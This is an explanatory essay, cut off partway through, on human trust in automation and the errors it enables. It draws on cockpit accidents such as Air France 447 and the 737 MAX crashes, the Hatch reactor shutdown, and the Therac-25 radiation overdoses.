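# Human trust in automation in hospitals, aircraft and nuclear plants, and the errors it makes possible

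## What is automation in a critical system, and what does it mean to trust it?

Automation is technology that gathers information, analyses it, makes decisions or carries out actions in place of a person. Hospitals, aircraft and nuclear plants all depend on it, and a failure in any of them can kill people. Automation prevents many of the slips that tired or hurried people make, but it also changes the work left to people. This creates new errors, many of which depend on how much people trust the automation.

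Garmin's *Altitude Hold Mode (ALT)* (2026) describes a flight-control system that can keep an aeroplane level. When the pilot presses a key, the system sets the current altitude, to the nearest 10 feet, as its target, shows a green "ALT" on the display and holds that height. The pilots' responsibilities do not change. Under *Flightpath Management* (2022), guidance for airlines from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, each pilot should always know the aircraft's current and intended path and be fully able to fly it by hand. One pilot controls the path, with or without the autopilot, and the other should be ready to take over.

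When a hospital doctor types a prescription into ordering software, the software requires a complete order in a standard format and may suggest a dose. More elaborate versions compare the drug with the patient's allergies, test results and other medicines, and either show a warning or show nothing. The doctor still has to choose the drug, judge whether a warning matters for this patient, and notice whatever the software has no rule for. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) reports that in usability tests such systems still let unsafe orders through, and that clinicians could easily bypass the safety steps.

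The nuclear example is an automatic shutdown at the Hatch plant in Georgia on April 23, 2026, described in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Event Notification Report for April 24, 2026* (2026). Unit 1 was at full power when the valves that admit steam to its turbine closed over about a minute. Pressure in the reactor rose, and the protection system, which stops the reactor when a measurement passes a set limit, shut it down. The operators then stabilised the plant, kept the reactor supplied with water, and removed the heat that nuclear fuel goes on producing after shutdown by sending steam around the turbine to the condenser. The cause of the valve closure was unknown and still had to be found.

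### Four stages of a task

Automated systems differ in how much work they take over from people. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides that work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A single system can automate each stage to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic.

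The protection system at Hatch is automatic at every stage. It measures the pressure, compares it with the limit, selects a shutdown and carries it out. Ordering software gathers and analyses much of the information and makes some of the decisions, but the doctor signs the order. With altitude hold, the pilot makes the main decision, which height to keep, and the machine does nearly everything else. A large language model (LLM), such as ChatGPT, is an AI system trained on text that answers questions in fluent prose. When a doctor consults one, it resembles the ordering software, because it analyses and recommends and the doctor acts.

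The degree of automation is how much of a task the machine does across the four stages, and it rises when the machine takes on another stage or more of one. Software that highlights an abnormal blood result has a low degree of automation, software that also proposes a drug has a higher one, and a pump that adjusts the dose by itself has a higher one still. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to choose the degree by its effect on human performance, and then to weigh the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision. They reasoned that automation changes what people do and can add coordination work as well as remove work. Researchers dispute whether a higher degree makes critical systems safer, and Jamieson and Skraaning, who study human performance in complex systems, think that models built on such stages may not describe how operators of such systems behave.

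### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper mainly about industrial process plants, is the best-known account of the work that automation leaves to people. Bainbridge, a psychologist, used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances whose result is the opposite of what one would expect.

She starts with designers, who may think the human operator unreliable and inefficient and so try to remove the operator from the system. But designers also make errors, which can become a major source of operating problems. They also automate only the tasks they can work out how to automate. The operator is left with the rest, which may be "an arbitrary collection of tasks" with little support for doing them. These are mainly monitoring the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, taking over or calling someone who can.

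Taking over from automation requires skill with the controls. Studies of process operators found that experienced operators change the output smoothly and quickly with few actions, while inexperienced operators make it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skill decays without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may have become a novice again. Researchers use the term "loss of skill" for a decline in what a person can do unaided after a period of working with automation. This loss matters most when a person takes over because something is wrong. The process may then need unusual handling, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than average.

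Operators' knowledge of a plant also fades when they don't use it. People more easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, which classroom teaching cannot replace. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that their successors would lack those skills. Operators also need to know what the process is doing at the moment, so manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who must suddenly take over from a machine has had no such preparation and decides on minimal information.

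Bainbridge thought that monitoring an automated system was beyond people, because laboratory work on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm is therefore needed to detect problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to write down readings does not solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it can no longer be controlled.

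A company also asks the operator to check a computer that it installed because the computer does the job better. Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor has "an impossible task" when the computer decides faster than a person can follow and weighs more factors than a person can. This conclusion doesn't apply to all automation. A pilot can check altitude hold by looking at the altimeter, but a doctor may have no comparable way to check a recommendation based on hundreds of variables.

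The argument also applies differently to different workplaces. Bainbridge held that only a reliable automatic response can deal with failures that develop within seconds, as in some reactors, and that shutdown should also be automatic where it is simple and cheap. An aircraft can't shut down in flight, so when the autopilot disconnects, the pilots have to fly it themselves.

Bainbridge's paper reasons from earlier studies and reports no experiment of its own, so its predictions needed testing. Strauch, an accident investigator at the US National Transportation Safety Board, tried to test them against later accidents in a 2017 paper also titled *Ironies of Automation*. In one accident, the captain and staff captain of a cruise ship had entered the wrong sea conditions into the automatic navigation system, and the ship began to wander about its course. When alarms showed that the steering had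 reached its limit, the two officers raised the limit, which allowed wider turns. They then left the bridge, handing the watch to the second mate, who did not know about the settings. When the turns grew, he followed the standard advice and took manual control, but his corrections swung the ship further each time until it heeled by 24 degrees. Of the 4,454 people on board, 298 were injured. Bainbridge had described much the same sequence, in which an operator takes over, sets the process swinging, and cannot tell whether the system or his own handling is at fault.

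Strauch judged the ironies still unresolved and expected them to remain so, because nobody can promise a flawless system and the public will therefore want a person on hand. He added that, increasingly since 1983, designers had supplied more functions than training covers, so people qualify on systems they do not fully understand. One result is mode confusion, or believing the automation is in one operating state when it is in another. Mode confusion is possible even with altitude hold. On the Garmin system, the altitude the machine is holding and the altitude the pilot has selected are separate figures in separate places, and the system changes from capturing an altitude to holding it without a further command.

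Yet Strauch also found that accidents had become rarer. When Bainbridge wrote, two or three major airliner accidents a year were not uncommon in the United States. In 2017, the country's most recent fatal jet airliner accident had been in 2013. He credited better equipment, procedures, oversight and training, and some of that equipment, such as systems that warn of high ground ahead, is automated. Both findings can be true, since automation may prevent many more accidents than result from the tasks it leaves to people. Strauch's cases cannot show whether it does, because he chose them to illustrate Bainbridge's points and they provide little evidence of how often people take over successfully.

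### Trust, reliance and the ways they go wrong

Trust partly determines whether people use a machine and how closely they watch it. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that drew on research into trust between people, defined trust as a person's attitude that the machine will help achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. Trust in this sense hardly arises when nothing is at stake.

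Reliance is the act of leaving a task to the machine or following its advice, whatever the person's attitude to it. Other researchers had defined trust as a willingness to depend on someone, or even as the act of depending. Lee and See separated the attitude from the act because other factors also affect reliance, including workload and the person's confidence in doing the job alone. An operator may trust an automatic controller but lack the time to switch it on. A nurse might doubt a machine's recommendation and follow it anyway because the ward is too busy to work out another. The distinction matters when reading accident reports because they record what people did, and investigators can often only infer how much those people trusted the machine.

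People's trust in a machine changes as they gain experience with it, and the aim is for that trust to be accurate, whether that means raising or lowering it. Calibrated trust matches what the machine can do in the situation at hand. Overtrust exceeds the machine's abilities, and distrust falls short of them. Lee and See added two refinements, resolution and specificity. Trust has good resolution when it follows real differences in capability, so that people trust a much worse machine much less. It has high specificity when it applies to a particular function or mode. For example, a pilot may trust the autopilot to hold altitude but doubt its handling of a complicated approach.

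Poorly calibrated trust can lead to misuse, which is relying on automation when one should not, or disuse, which is rejecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See took these terms from a 1997 review by Parasuraman and Riley. In one case of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* kept relying on its navigation system after it malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. An example of disuse is a plant Bainbridge knew of, where managers had to be present on the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual.

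A table can sort individual events by what the machine did and what the person did. A machine that fails to give a needed warning counts as wrong.

| | The person relies on the machine | The person does not rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| **The machine is right** | Appropriate reliance: the doctor heeds a valid allergy warning | Disuse: the doctor dismisses a valid allergy warning |
| **The machine is wrong** | Misuse. Omission error: the doctor misses a dangerous combination of drugs because no warning appeared. Commission error: the doctor accepts a wrong suggested dose | Appropriate rejection: the doctor notices that the suggested dose is wrong and changes it |

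An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, and a commission error is acting on the machine's wrong advice. In both cases, the person relies on the machine when it is wrong. Two habits make these errors more likely. Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its possible failures call for. Automation bias is giving a machine's output more weight than the other available evidence supports.

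The table is limited because it classifies outcomes, and a sensible policy can have a bad outcome. Someone who relies on a machine that is right 999 times in 1,000, and checks it as often as its failures warrant, will still sometimes end up in the lower left cell. Calling that person complacent would require evidence that they were already checking too rarely before the failure.

A person who ignores an alarm may have learned to do so after repeated false alarms. Parasuraman and Riley named false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and traced many of them to designers who set the alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the real problem is. The useful measure is the alarm's predictive value, the share of its soundings that signal a real problem. When that share is low, most of the warnings a person dismisses are false, and the habit of dismissing them carries over to the few that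 are real.

### The objection to "human error"

Every error in the table is something a person did, but the way automation is designed and managed can contribute to these errors. Parasuraman and Riley used a further term, abuse, for automation that designers and managers introduce without due regard for the consequences for human performance. They argued that abuse promotes both misuse and disuse. Strauch recalls a dispute over whether to blame operators or systems after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Findings of operator error led to calls to remove operators altogether, while the sociologist Charles Perrow and the engineer Jens Rasmussen looked for the causes in the systems the operators had to run.

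Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extended the criticism to human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines. They argued that the field has treated people as unreliable components whose variability must be controlled through training, procedures, design and automation. In their view, this variability makes imperfect designs work. They cited a study of operating theatres where new monitoring equipment did not suit heart operations. Before each operation, the staff went through an elaborate reconfiguration so that they could follow rapid changes in blood pressure, and they came to call the result the "normal" screen. The fault in the design would not appear in a record of errors, because the staff had worked around it.

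Hollnagel and Dekker argued that when people cannot cope with an automated system, the only thing left is to blame them for not being perfect. They cited the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. The manufacturer had insisted that pilots of earlier 737s needed no training to move to the new model, and neither the pilots nor their airlines knew about software that could push the nose down. Some commentators still blamed the crews. "Human error" is a poor explanation of such an accident because it ends the inquiry before anyone examines the decisions about what pilots would be told.

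The objection can also go too far. Hollnagel and Dekker argue from examples and do not measure how often human variability rescues a system and how often it harms one. On the cruise ship, after the second mate's corrections had made the swings worse, the captain and staff captain ran back to the bridge and steadied the ship with the same equipment, so the mate's actions made a difference. But investigators faulted the two senior officers' settings and the crew's inadequate training on the navigation system. The mate's corrections explain why the ship heeled so far, but not why it was already wandering when he took the watch.

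## What errors has cockpit automation brought about?

Cockpit automation has misled crews in three main ways. It has sometimes changed what it was doing without the pilots noticing. It has also disconnected at a bad moment, leaving them to fly an aircraft whose condition they did not understand. On the Boeing 737 MAX, it moved the controls through a function that the crew in the first crash had never heard of. Investigators' reports on five crashes between 2009 and 2019 describe how these errors came about.

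An autopilot steers the aircraft, an autothrottle sets the engines' thrust, and a flight director uses bars on the main display to show the pilot how far to raise the nose or bank the wings. Each has several modes, and short labels on the display show which are active. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. It grows when an aircraft slows down while holding its path. If it grows too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. A crew unhappy with a landing approach can "go around" by adding power, climbing away and trying again.

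### Modes that change without the crew noticing

On 25 February 2009, Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul, crashed about a mile from Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots. The Dutch Safety Board (2010) found that the left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, had shown −8 feet during the approach. The autothrottle relied on that reading and cut the thrust, as it normally does just before touchdown.

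Meanwhile, the autopilot kept the aircraft on the glideslope, a radio beam that marks the correct descent path. With the engines near idle, it could do this only by raising the nose, which slowed the aircraft further. Both systems responded to their inputs as designed.

The crew could see the airspeed falling, the nose rising, the thrust levers at idle and a label reading "RETARD", the name of the landing mode. But for part of the approach they had good reason to expect low thrust. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, air traffic control had brought them in high and close to the runway, so the aircraft had to lose height and speed. At first, the wrong mode gave roughly the same thrust as the right mode would have. The crew were also busy. *Automation at Odds* (Lacagnina, 2010) describes a captain acting as instructor, a first officer still gaining experience of the route, and a safety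 pilot observing them. By the time they reacted, the aircraft was too low to recover from the stall.

The investigation attributed the TK1951 accident to a combination of air traffic control's handling of the flight, an altimeter fault, and the crew's departures from procedure, above all their failure to act on signs that they should go around. They should have gone around at 1,000 feet, when the approach was already unstable, according to a summary published with *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation into accident of TK1951* (Dekker, 2009), a separate study of the crew's actions.

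The altimeter fault was well known. Albright, a pilot who writes accident case studies, notes that the radio altimeter was the most frequent maintenance complaint at Turkish Airlines, and that the same aircraft had gone into landing mode in flight twice before. Boeing knew this could happen, but reasoned that the cockpit gave crews ample warning. Albright thought the Dutch report blamed Boeing and treated the pilots almost as bystanders. According to Wikipedia's *Turkish Airlines Flight 1951*, a 2020 *New York Times* investigation made nearly the opposite complaint, that the Dutch had left out or played down criticism of Boeing under pressure from the company and US officials.

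Four years later, another crew lost speed on approach, this time without a faulty sensor. Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul, struck a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco on 6 July 2013, and three of the 291 passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described the sequence in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014). The aircraft was too high, and the pilot flying chose an autopilot mode called "flight level change speed" to bring it down faster. That mode steers towards the altitude the crew has selected, which was above the aircraft, so the aircraft began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which switched the autothrottle to HOLD, a mode in which it does not control speed.

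None of the three pilots watching the approach noticed the switch. At 500 feet, the aircraft was at the right speed, 137 knots, but it was slowing quickly and descending at 1,200 feet a minute instead of the 700 or so it needed. Lights beside the runway then showed the crew that they were sinking below the proper path. They noticed they were too low and slow at about 200 feet, but began to abort the landing only below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer climb away.

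The pilot flying believed the autothrottle would "wake up" and keep the speed safe. The 777 had such a feature, but it did not work in HOLD, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Other Asiana pilots had similar gaps in their knowledge. Roger Cox, a senior NTSB investigator, said that if the feature had worked in HOLD, thrust would probably have risen 20 seconds before impact, which might have prevented the accident.

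The flight director switches, which control the guidance bars, also affected whether the autothrottle would protect the aircraft's speed, a link few pilots would guess. Asiana's pilots had an informal habit of switching both off on a visual approach and then turning one back on. If both had been off at the same moment, the autothrottle would have gone back to controlling speed and held 137 knots, but on this flight they were never off together. The NTSB noted that the 777's manuals did not mention this habit.

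The NTSB found that the probable causes were the Asiana crew's mismanagement of the descent, unintended shutting off of speed control, poor monitoring of airspeed and late go-around. The contributing factors it listed included the complexity of the automation and Boeing's and Asiana's inadequate explanations of it. Asiana argued that the aircraft should have held its speed in that mode, and KQED reported that US and European regulators had warned Boeing about the behaviour. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the NTSB asked the FAA to require better training on the 777's autothrottle and to review the design of its speed control.

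This is mode confusion, and researchers had reproduced it in simulators long before. Nadine Sarter and David Woods began with pilots' reports of being surprised by the flight management system, the computer that stores a route and guides the aircraft along it. For *Pilot Interaction with Cockpit Automation II* (1994), they built a simulated flight around the situations those reports suggested were troublesome. The pilots could make the system work in standard situations, but unusual and urgent ones exposed gaps in their knowledge of the system and in their understanding of what it was doing at the time.

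Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens later tracked the eyes of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots flying a one-hour scenario in a full simulator (*Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks*, 2007). The pilots watched basic readings, such as speed and height, much more than the mode labels. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, or to notice that the automation had changed mode by itself. Some looked at a label without working out what it meant for the aircraft's behaviour.

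We cannot use a scenario full of deliberate traps to estimate how often pilots get confused on ordinary flights. The results do show why adding a label may not help, and that mode confusion only partly explains the two crashes. Pilots in the eye-tracking study did look at their airspeed, and a crew that does so can catch the effect of a wrong mode without identifying the mode. The Turkish and Asiana crews missed both the mode and the speed. The NTSB attributed the Asiana crew's poor monitoring to expectation, workload, fatigue and reliance on the automation, but did not measure how much reliance contributed.

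### When the autopilot disconnects

Air France flight 447 was cruising over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet on the night of 1 June 2009, with the captain resting and two co-pilots at the controls. Ice crystals probably blocked the Airbus A330's pitot probes, the tubes that sense airspeed, and the speed readings became inconsistent. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight control computers switched from "normal law", in which they stop a pilot from stalling the aircraft, to an "alternate law" without that protection. Four minutes and 23 seconds later, the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board.

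The BEA, the French investigation authority, found in its *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) that the sensor fault made the left display show a wrong speed for 29 seconds and the right display for at most 61. The crew was expected to stabilise the aircraft, recognise the loss of speed readings and, if necessary, set a suitable nose angle and thrust. Instead, the pilot flying pulled the nose up sharply. In about a minute, the aircraft climbed some 3,000 feet, lost speed and left the range in which it could keep flying.

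The cockpit displays did little to help the crew. The aircraft's systems had detected that the speed readings conflicted, but displayed no message about it. The messages that did appear showed consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust and the change of control law. One gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which might suggest that the danger was flying too fast. For 34 of the 46 seconds between the disconnection and the start of the continuous stall warning, another alert was sounding.

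Both co-pilots said the speed readings had gone, but neither called for the procedure. The BEA had to infer the rest of their beliefs from recordings. It thought the pilot flying may have feared excessive speed, since he reduced thrust, tried to extend the speedbrakes and said he had the impression of "speed". He may also have shared a common belief that the aircraft could not stall. The flight director probably influenced him too. Its bars had disappeared with the speed readings, then came back on their own in a new mode that commanded a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. Because the bars had disappeared when the data were bad, their return made them look trustworthy.

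The stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. It stopped at about the time the captain returned to the cockpit, although the aircraft was by then deeply stalled. Airbus had designed the system to reject angle-of-attack readings when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, and the warning could not sound without valid readings. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. On at least two occasions, he responded by raising the nose, and the warning stopped.

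The stopping and restarting of the stall warning probably hindered the crew's diagnosis, but the BEA thought it was doubtless already too late to recover by the time the captain returned. The important failure came earlier, when the warning was continuous and correct, and the crew may have trusted the automation too little. Crews in earlier incidents with lost speed readings had also tended to regard the stall warning as surprising and irrelevant, and in turbulence at high altitude it could sound briefly when there was no real danger. The BEA concluded that other crews might well ignore the first short warning as this one had.

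It also criticised the reasoning behind the aircraft's safety assessment. Regulators and manufacturers had classified the loss of speed readings as a "major" failure because they expected pilots to quickly control the aircraft, diagnose the problem and find the right procedure. Yet in the earlier cruise incidents that the BEA studied, crews had never applied the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable speed. Nobody had concluded that the expectation was wrong, because those flights had ended safely. The two co-pilots had no high-altitude training in that procedure or in flying by hand.

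A French court acquitted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter in 2023, finding that they had made mistakes but that nobody could prove these had caused the crash. On 21 May 2026, the Paris appeal court reversed the acquittals and fined each company 225,000 euros, the maximum, as AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) reports. The presiding judge said that the lower court had ignored the chain of causes in which the pilots had acted. Both companies said they would appeal, according to AP's *Brazilian Grieving Father Still Seeks Justice After Airbus, Air France Guilty Verdict*.

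### A function the crew did not know about

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed its handling at high angles of attack. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that turned the horizontal tail to push the nose down, so that the MAX would handle like its predecessors. Boeing wanted to avoid applying for a new type certificate or having to give pilots more training (Albright, 2019).

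MCAS worked only while a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps up. It used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors on any flight. When that sensor's reading was high enough, MCAS turned the tail by up to 2.5 degrees to push the nose down. The pilot could reverse this with electric switches on the control wheel, but if the reading was still high five seconds after the pilot let go, MCAS acted again. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped automatic nose-down movement of the tail, but on the MAX this did not stop MCAS. To end the cycle, a crew had to cut the power to the tail's electric motor with two switches on the centre console.

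Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a misaligned angle-of-attack sensor. The control column shook to warn of a stall that was not happening, and the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and heights. The alert for a disagreement between the two sensors did not work on this aircraft. MCAS, an automated flight-control system, repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain countered it more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, who countered it less strongly, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

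The Lion Air pilots could not have correctly understood what was happening. The head of Indonesia's investigating committee said that neither the flight manual nor the pilots' training mentioned MCAS, according to HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*.

In its safety assessment of MCAS, Boeing followed FAA guidance and assumed that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds, but the Lion Air pilots took longer, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. The assessment also left out repeated false activations. Boeing therefore rated an MCAS malfunction as "major", the same grade that the loss of speed readings had on the A330. The Indonesian investigators found that the assumptions about the crew's response were incorrect and inconsistent with that rating. During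 development, Boeing had also increased the most that MCAS could turn the tail in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, which made a malfunction more dangerous.

A pilot who faces one clear fault and knows the remedy can plausibly respond in three seconds. The Lion Air crew had a shaking control column, conflicting instruments and a nose that dropped, came back under control and dropped again. The repeated drops did not look like the continuous runaway of the tail that pilots had trained for.

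The Indonesian committee blamed more than the design. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) counts nine contributing factors in the committee's report, and Bellamy (2019) lists the misaligned sensor, poor reporting and training of pilots, and a breakdown in the oversight of certification among the causes. The previous evening, another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault. They eventually cut the power to the tail motor and landed safely, but their written report left out the shaking control column and their use of the cutoff switches, so the next crew lacked the most useful information available. The earlier flight shows that the fault was survivable, but not that an average crew should have survived it.

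Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board, after MCAS again acted on a false sensor reading. By then, pilots had received a reminder of the procedure for cutting power to the tail motor with two switches. According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, the crew cut the power but could not adjust the tail by hand. Power to the motor later came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The NTSB later objected that Ethiopia's final report did not cover the crew's performance sufficiently. Even so, the crash weakens the argument that telling pilots about MCAS would have been enough.

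After the Lion Air crash, Boeing announced changes to how the sensors fed information to the cockpit, and better manuals and training (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, 2019). The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020 with a revised MCAS. The software now compares both sensors and does not act if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It acts only once for each high angle of attack, and it can never turn the tail further than a pilot can counter by pulling on the column. These changes remove the dependence on a single sensor and most of the dependence on a fast human response. The FAA also required simulator training on MCAS, so pilots now know about it.

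### Whose trust was misplaced

The pilot of Asiana 214 trusted the automation too much. He relied on a protection that did not exist in the mode he was in, an error that poor manuals encouraged. The Lion Air pilots cannot have trusted MCAS too much, because they did not know it existed. In that case Boeing's engineers and the FAA's certifiers misplaced their trust, accepting that one sensor would be reliable enough and that pilots would correct the problem if it failed.

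The second half of that judgement was trust in people, which appears in the other cases too. Boeing counted on 737 crews to notice when a bad altimeter closed the throttles. The A330's safety assessment relied on crews diagnosing the loss of their speed readings. These assumptions were easy to make because pilots usually coped. The throttles of the aircraft used for flight 1951 had closed in flight twice before without an accident, and the earlier crews who ignored the A330's procedure had landed safely. Successful rescues may show only that the crews had enough time, but they can be mistaken for evidence that a design is safe.

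Albright draws a different lesson from the MAX, and fears that the argument over Boeing's design will obscure the need for better pilot training. The criticism of the design and the call for better training can both be right. Certifiers have to assume something about pilots when they approve an aircraft, but an assumption such as a three-second response can be tested in a simulator, with ordinary crews and the real combination of alarms, before anyone relies on it.

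### What the FAA's working group found

Individual accidents are weak evidence of how common such errors are. The broadest review is the *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), by a joint working group from the FAA, the industry and universities that included Sarter and Woods. It covered the systems that manage an aircraft's path, including autopilots, autothrottles and flight management systems. The group examined 26 accidents, 20 major incidents and 734 voluntary incident reports, most of them from pilots. It also had results from 9,155 ordinary flights with trained observers in the cockpit, and it interviewed airlines, manufacturers and a training organisation.

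Its 28 findings begin with commercial aviation's accident rate, which was the lowest in the industry's history. Automated systems had contributed significantly to that. The aviation system also depends on pilots, who routinely reduce risk. Observers recorded an equipment malfunction on 20% of ordinary flights, and crews handled nearly all of these malfunctions without harm.

The group then listed four weaknesses in the way pilots use automation. Pilots sometimes rely on it too much and hesitate to intervene. They still confuse its modes and make mistakes in programming flight management systems. The fourth, newer weakness involves software that calculates or presents information instead of steering the aircraft. At Chicago's Midway airport in 2005, a jet ran off the runway after its crew had used a laptop program to calculate the landing distance without fully knowing the program's assumptions.

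The group counted how often accident investigators had named particular factors:

| Factor | Share of the 26 accidents |
|---|---|
| Poor coordination between the pilots | over 60% |
| Pilots "out of the control loop" and unprepared to take over | over 50% |
| Reliance on automation reduced the pilots' awareness of their situation | over 50% |
| Errors in selecting a mode | 27% |
| Overconfidence in automated systems | about 25% |
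| Equipment malfunction | 15% |

The group warned against reading these figures as rates for aviation as a whole. It had picked accidents that involved the systems under study, so reliance on automation was bound to appear often. The 27% is only seven of 26 accidents. The categories also overlap, and they are based on the judgement of investigators who knew how each flight had ended. The table can still support the claim that overreliance is a recurring factor in accidents involving these systems.

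Malfunctions appeared in 15% of the accidents but in more than half of the major incidents, which the group regarded as cases where pilots had successfully managed the problem. That fits the idea that crews usually handle faults well, and it suggests that many of the accidents involved equipment working as designed, as on Asiana 214.

Mode confusion had persisted after a 1996 FAA report identified it, although manufacturers had changed some displays and some airlines had told pilots to call out every mode change. The group judged these measures only partly successful. On the observed flights, even crews who made the correct callouts and cross-checks were not fully protected from mode confusion. The crews who avoided trouble knew the system well enough to anticipate what a mode would do before they selected it, and they discussed it in more depth than the rules required. Several airlines admitted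 that their emphasis on mode labels had distracted pilots from the aircraft's actual path.

Pilots often acquired that knowledge after their training. In a Boeing survey that the group cited, 62% of pilots said they needed three to twelve months of airline flying to become comfortable with the flight management system. Only a quarter of pilots felt their training had prepared them adequately for the difficulties they met in their first six months on a new type.

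The observers also found that pilots often skipped the required cross-checks of entered data, and that this rarely affected the flight. The group thought the systems had become so reliable that pilots saw little benefit in checking them. One airline called this a "lack of suspicion" and was trying to train its pilots to be more suspicious. The group doubted that stricter procedures alone would work, because crews skip checks when they are short of time, and air traffic control often adds to the rush. One airline said only one flight in ten followed the route its pilots had first entered.

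In the short term, the group recommended better training and procedures for mode awareness. In the longer term, it wanted manufacturers to reduce the number and complexity of modes and give pilots clearer feedback when a mode changes. It also wanted airlines to write their policies around the flight path, with automation as one tool among several for managing it. Its list of systems did not include anything like MCAS, which operated only when the autopilot was off. The group had studied how pilots use automation they know about, and the Lion Air crew did not know about MCAS when it activated on their flight five years later.

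## What errors have come from automation in hospitals?

Hospital staff often have no separate instrument, like a pilot's altimeter, to check a machine against, and a patient may show no sign of harm for hours or weeks. Staff therefore depend heavily on what the machine displays and what its maker has told them about it.

### The Therac-25 overdoses

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) sold the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with radiation. Hospitals installed eleven, and six patients received overdoses from them between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits and the records of US and Canadian regulators.

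The machine had two modes. For shallow tumours it used a weak electron beam, which magnets spread over the treatment area. For deeper ones it used a beam about 100 times stronger, which struck a target to produce X-rays, much of which a metal filter then absorbed. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was in the electron position, it reached the patient without passing through the target or filter.

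An earlier model, the Therac-20, had guarded against this with independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that kept the beam off when the set-up was wrong. On the Therac-25, AECL gave most of that job to software, some of it reused from older machines. In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL excluded programming errors and put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion, without justifying the figure.

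On 21 March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, was setting up a man's ninth treatment when she typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, a common slip because most treatments used X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed the return key several times to keep the other settings. The screen showed that the settings were verified and the beam was ready. When she turned the beam on, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and "treatment pause", which indicated a minor problem. The dose monitor showed that 6 of 202 units had been delivered. She pressed "P" to proceed, as she normally did after a pause.

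The patient felt something like an electric shock, and the beam hit him again as he was getting off the table. The operator had no working video or audio link to the treatment room that day. Based on later simulations, he received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of the planned 180. The patient died of complications five months later.

The fault depended on how fast she typed. The machine took about eight seconds to set the magnets that steer the beam, and the program checked for changes to the prescription only during the first part of that time. A quick operator could correct the mode and return to the bottom of the screen before the eight seconds were up. One part of the program then put the turntable in the electron position, while another kept the beam strength for X-rays. The beam was so strong that it overwhelmed the detectors that measured the dose, so the screen showed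 an underdose.

The operator had little reason to suspect any of this. The manual did not explain the malfunction codes, and the machine stopped often. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate faults on some days. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that she had become insensitive to the messages. She had been told in training that there were "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible.

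AECL gave hospitals the same assurance. In June 1985, a woman in Marietta, Georgia, told the technician "You burned me", and the technician replied that this was not possible. The hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could fail to spread its electron beam, and AECL's engineers said it could not. In July, a machine in Hamilton, Ontario, stopped repeatedly during one treatment and showed "no dose" each time, but the patient received an estimated 13,000 to 17,000 rads. AECL blamed a small switch that sensed the turntable's position, although it could not reproduce the failure. It then told hospitals that its modifications had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer.

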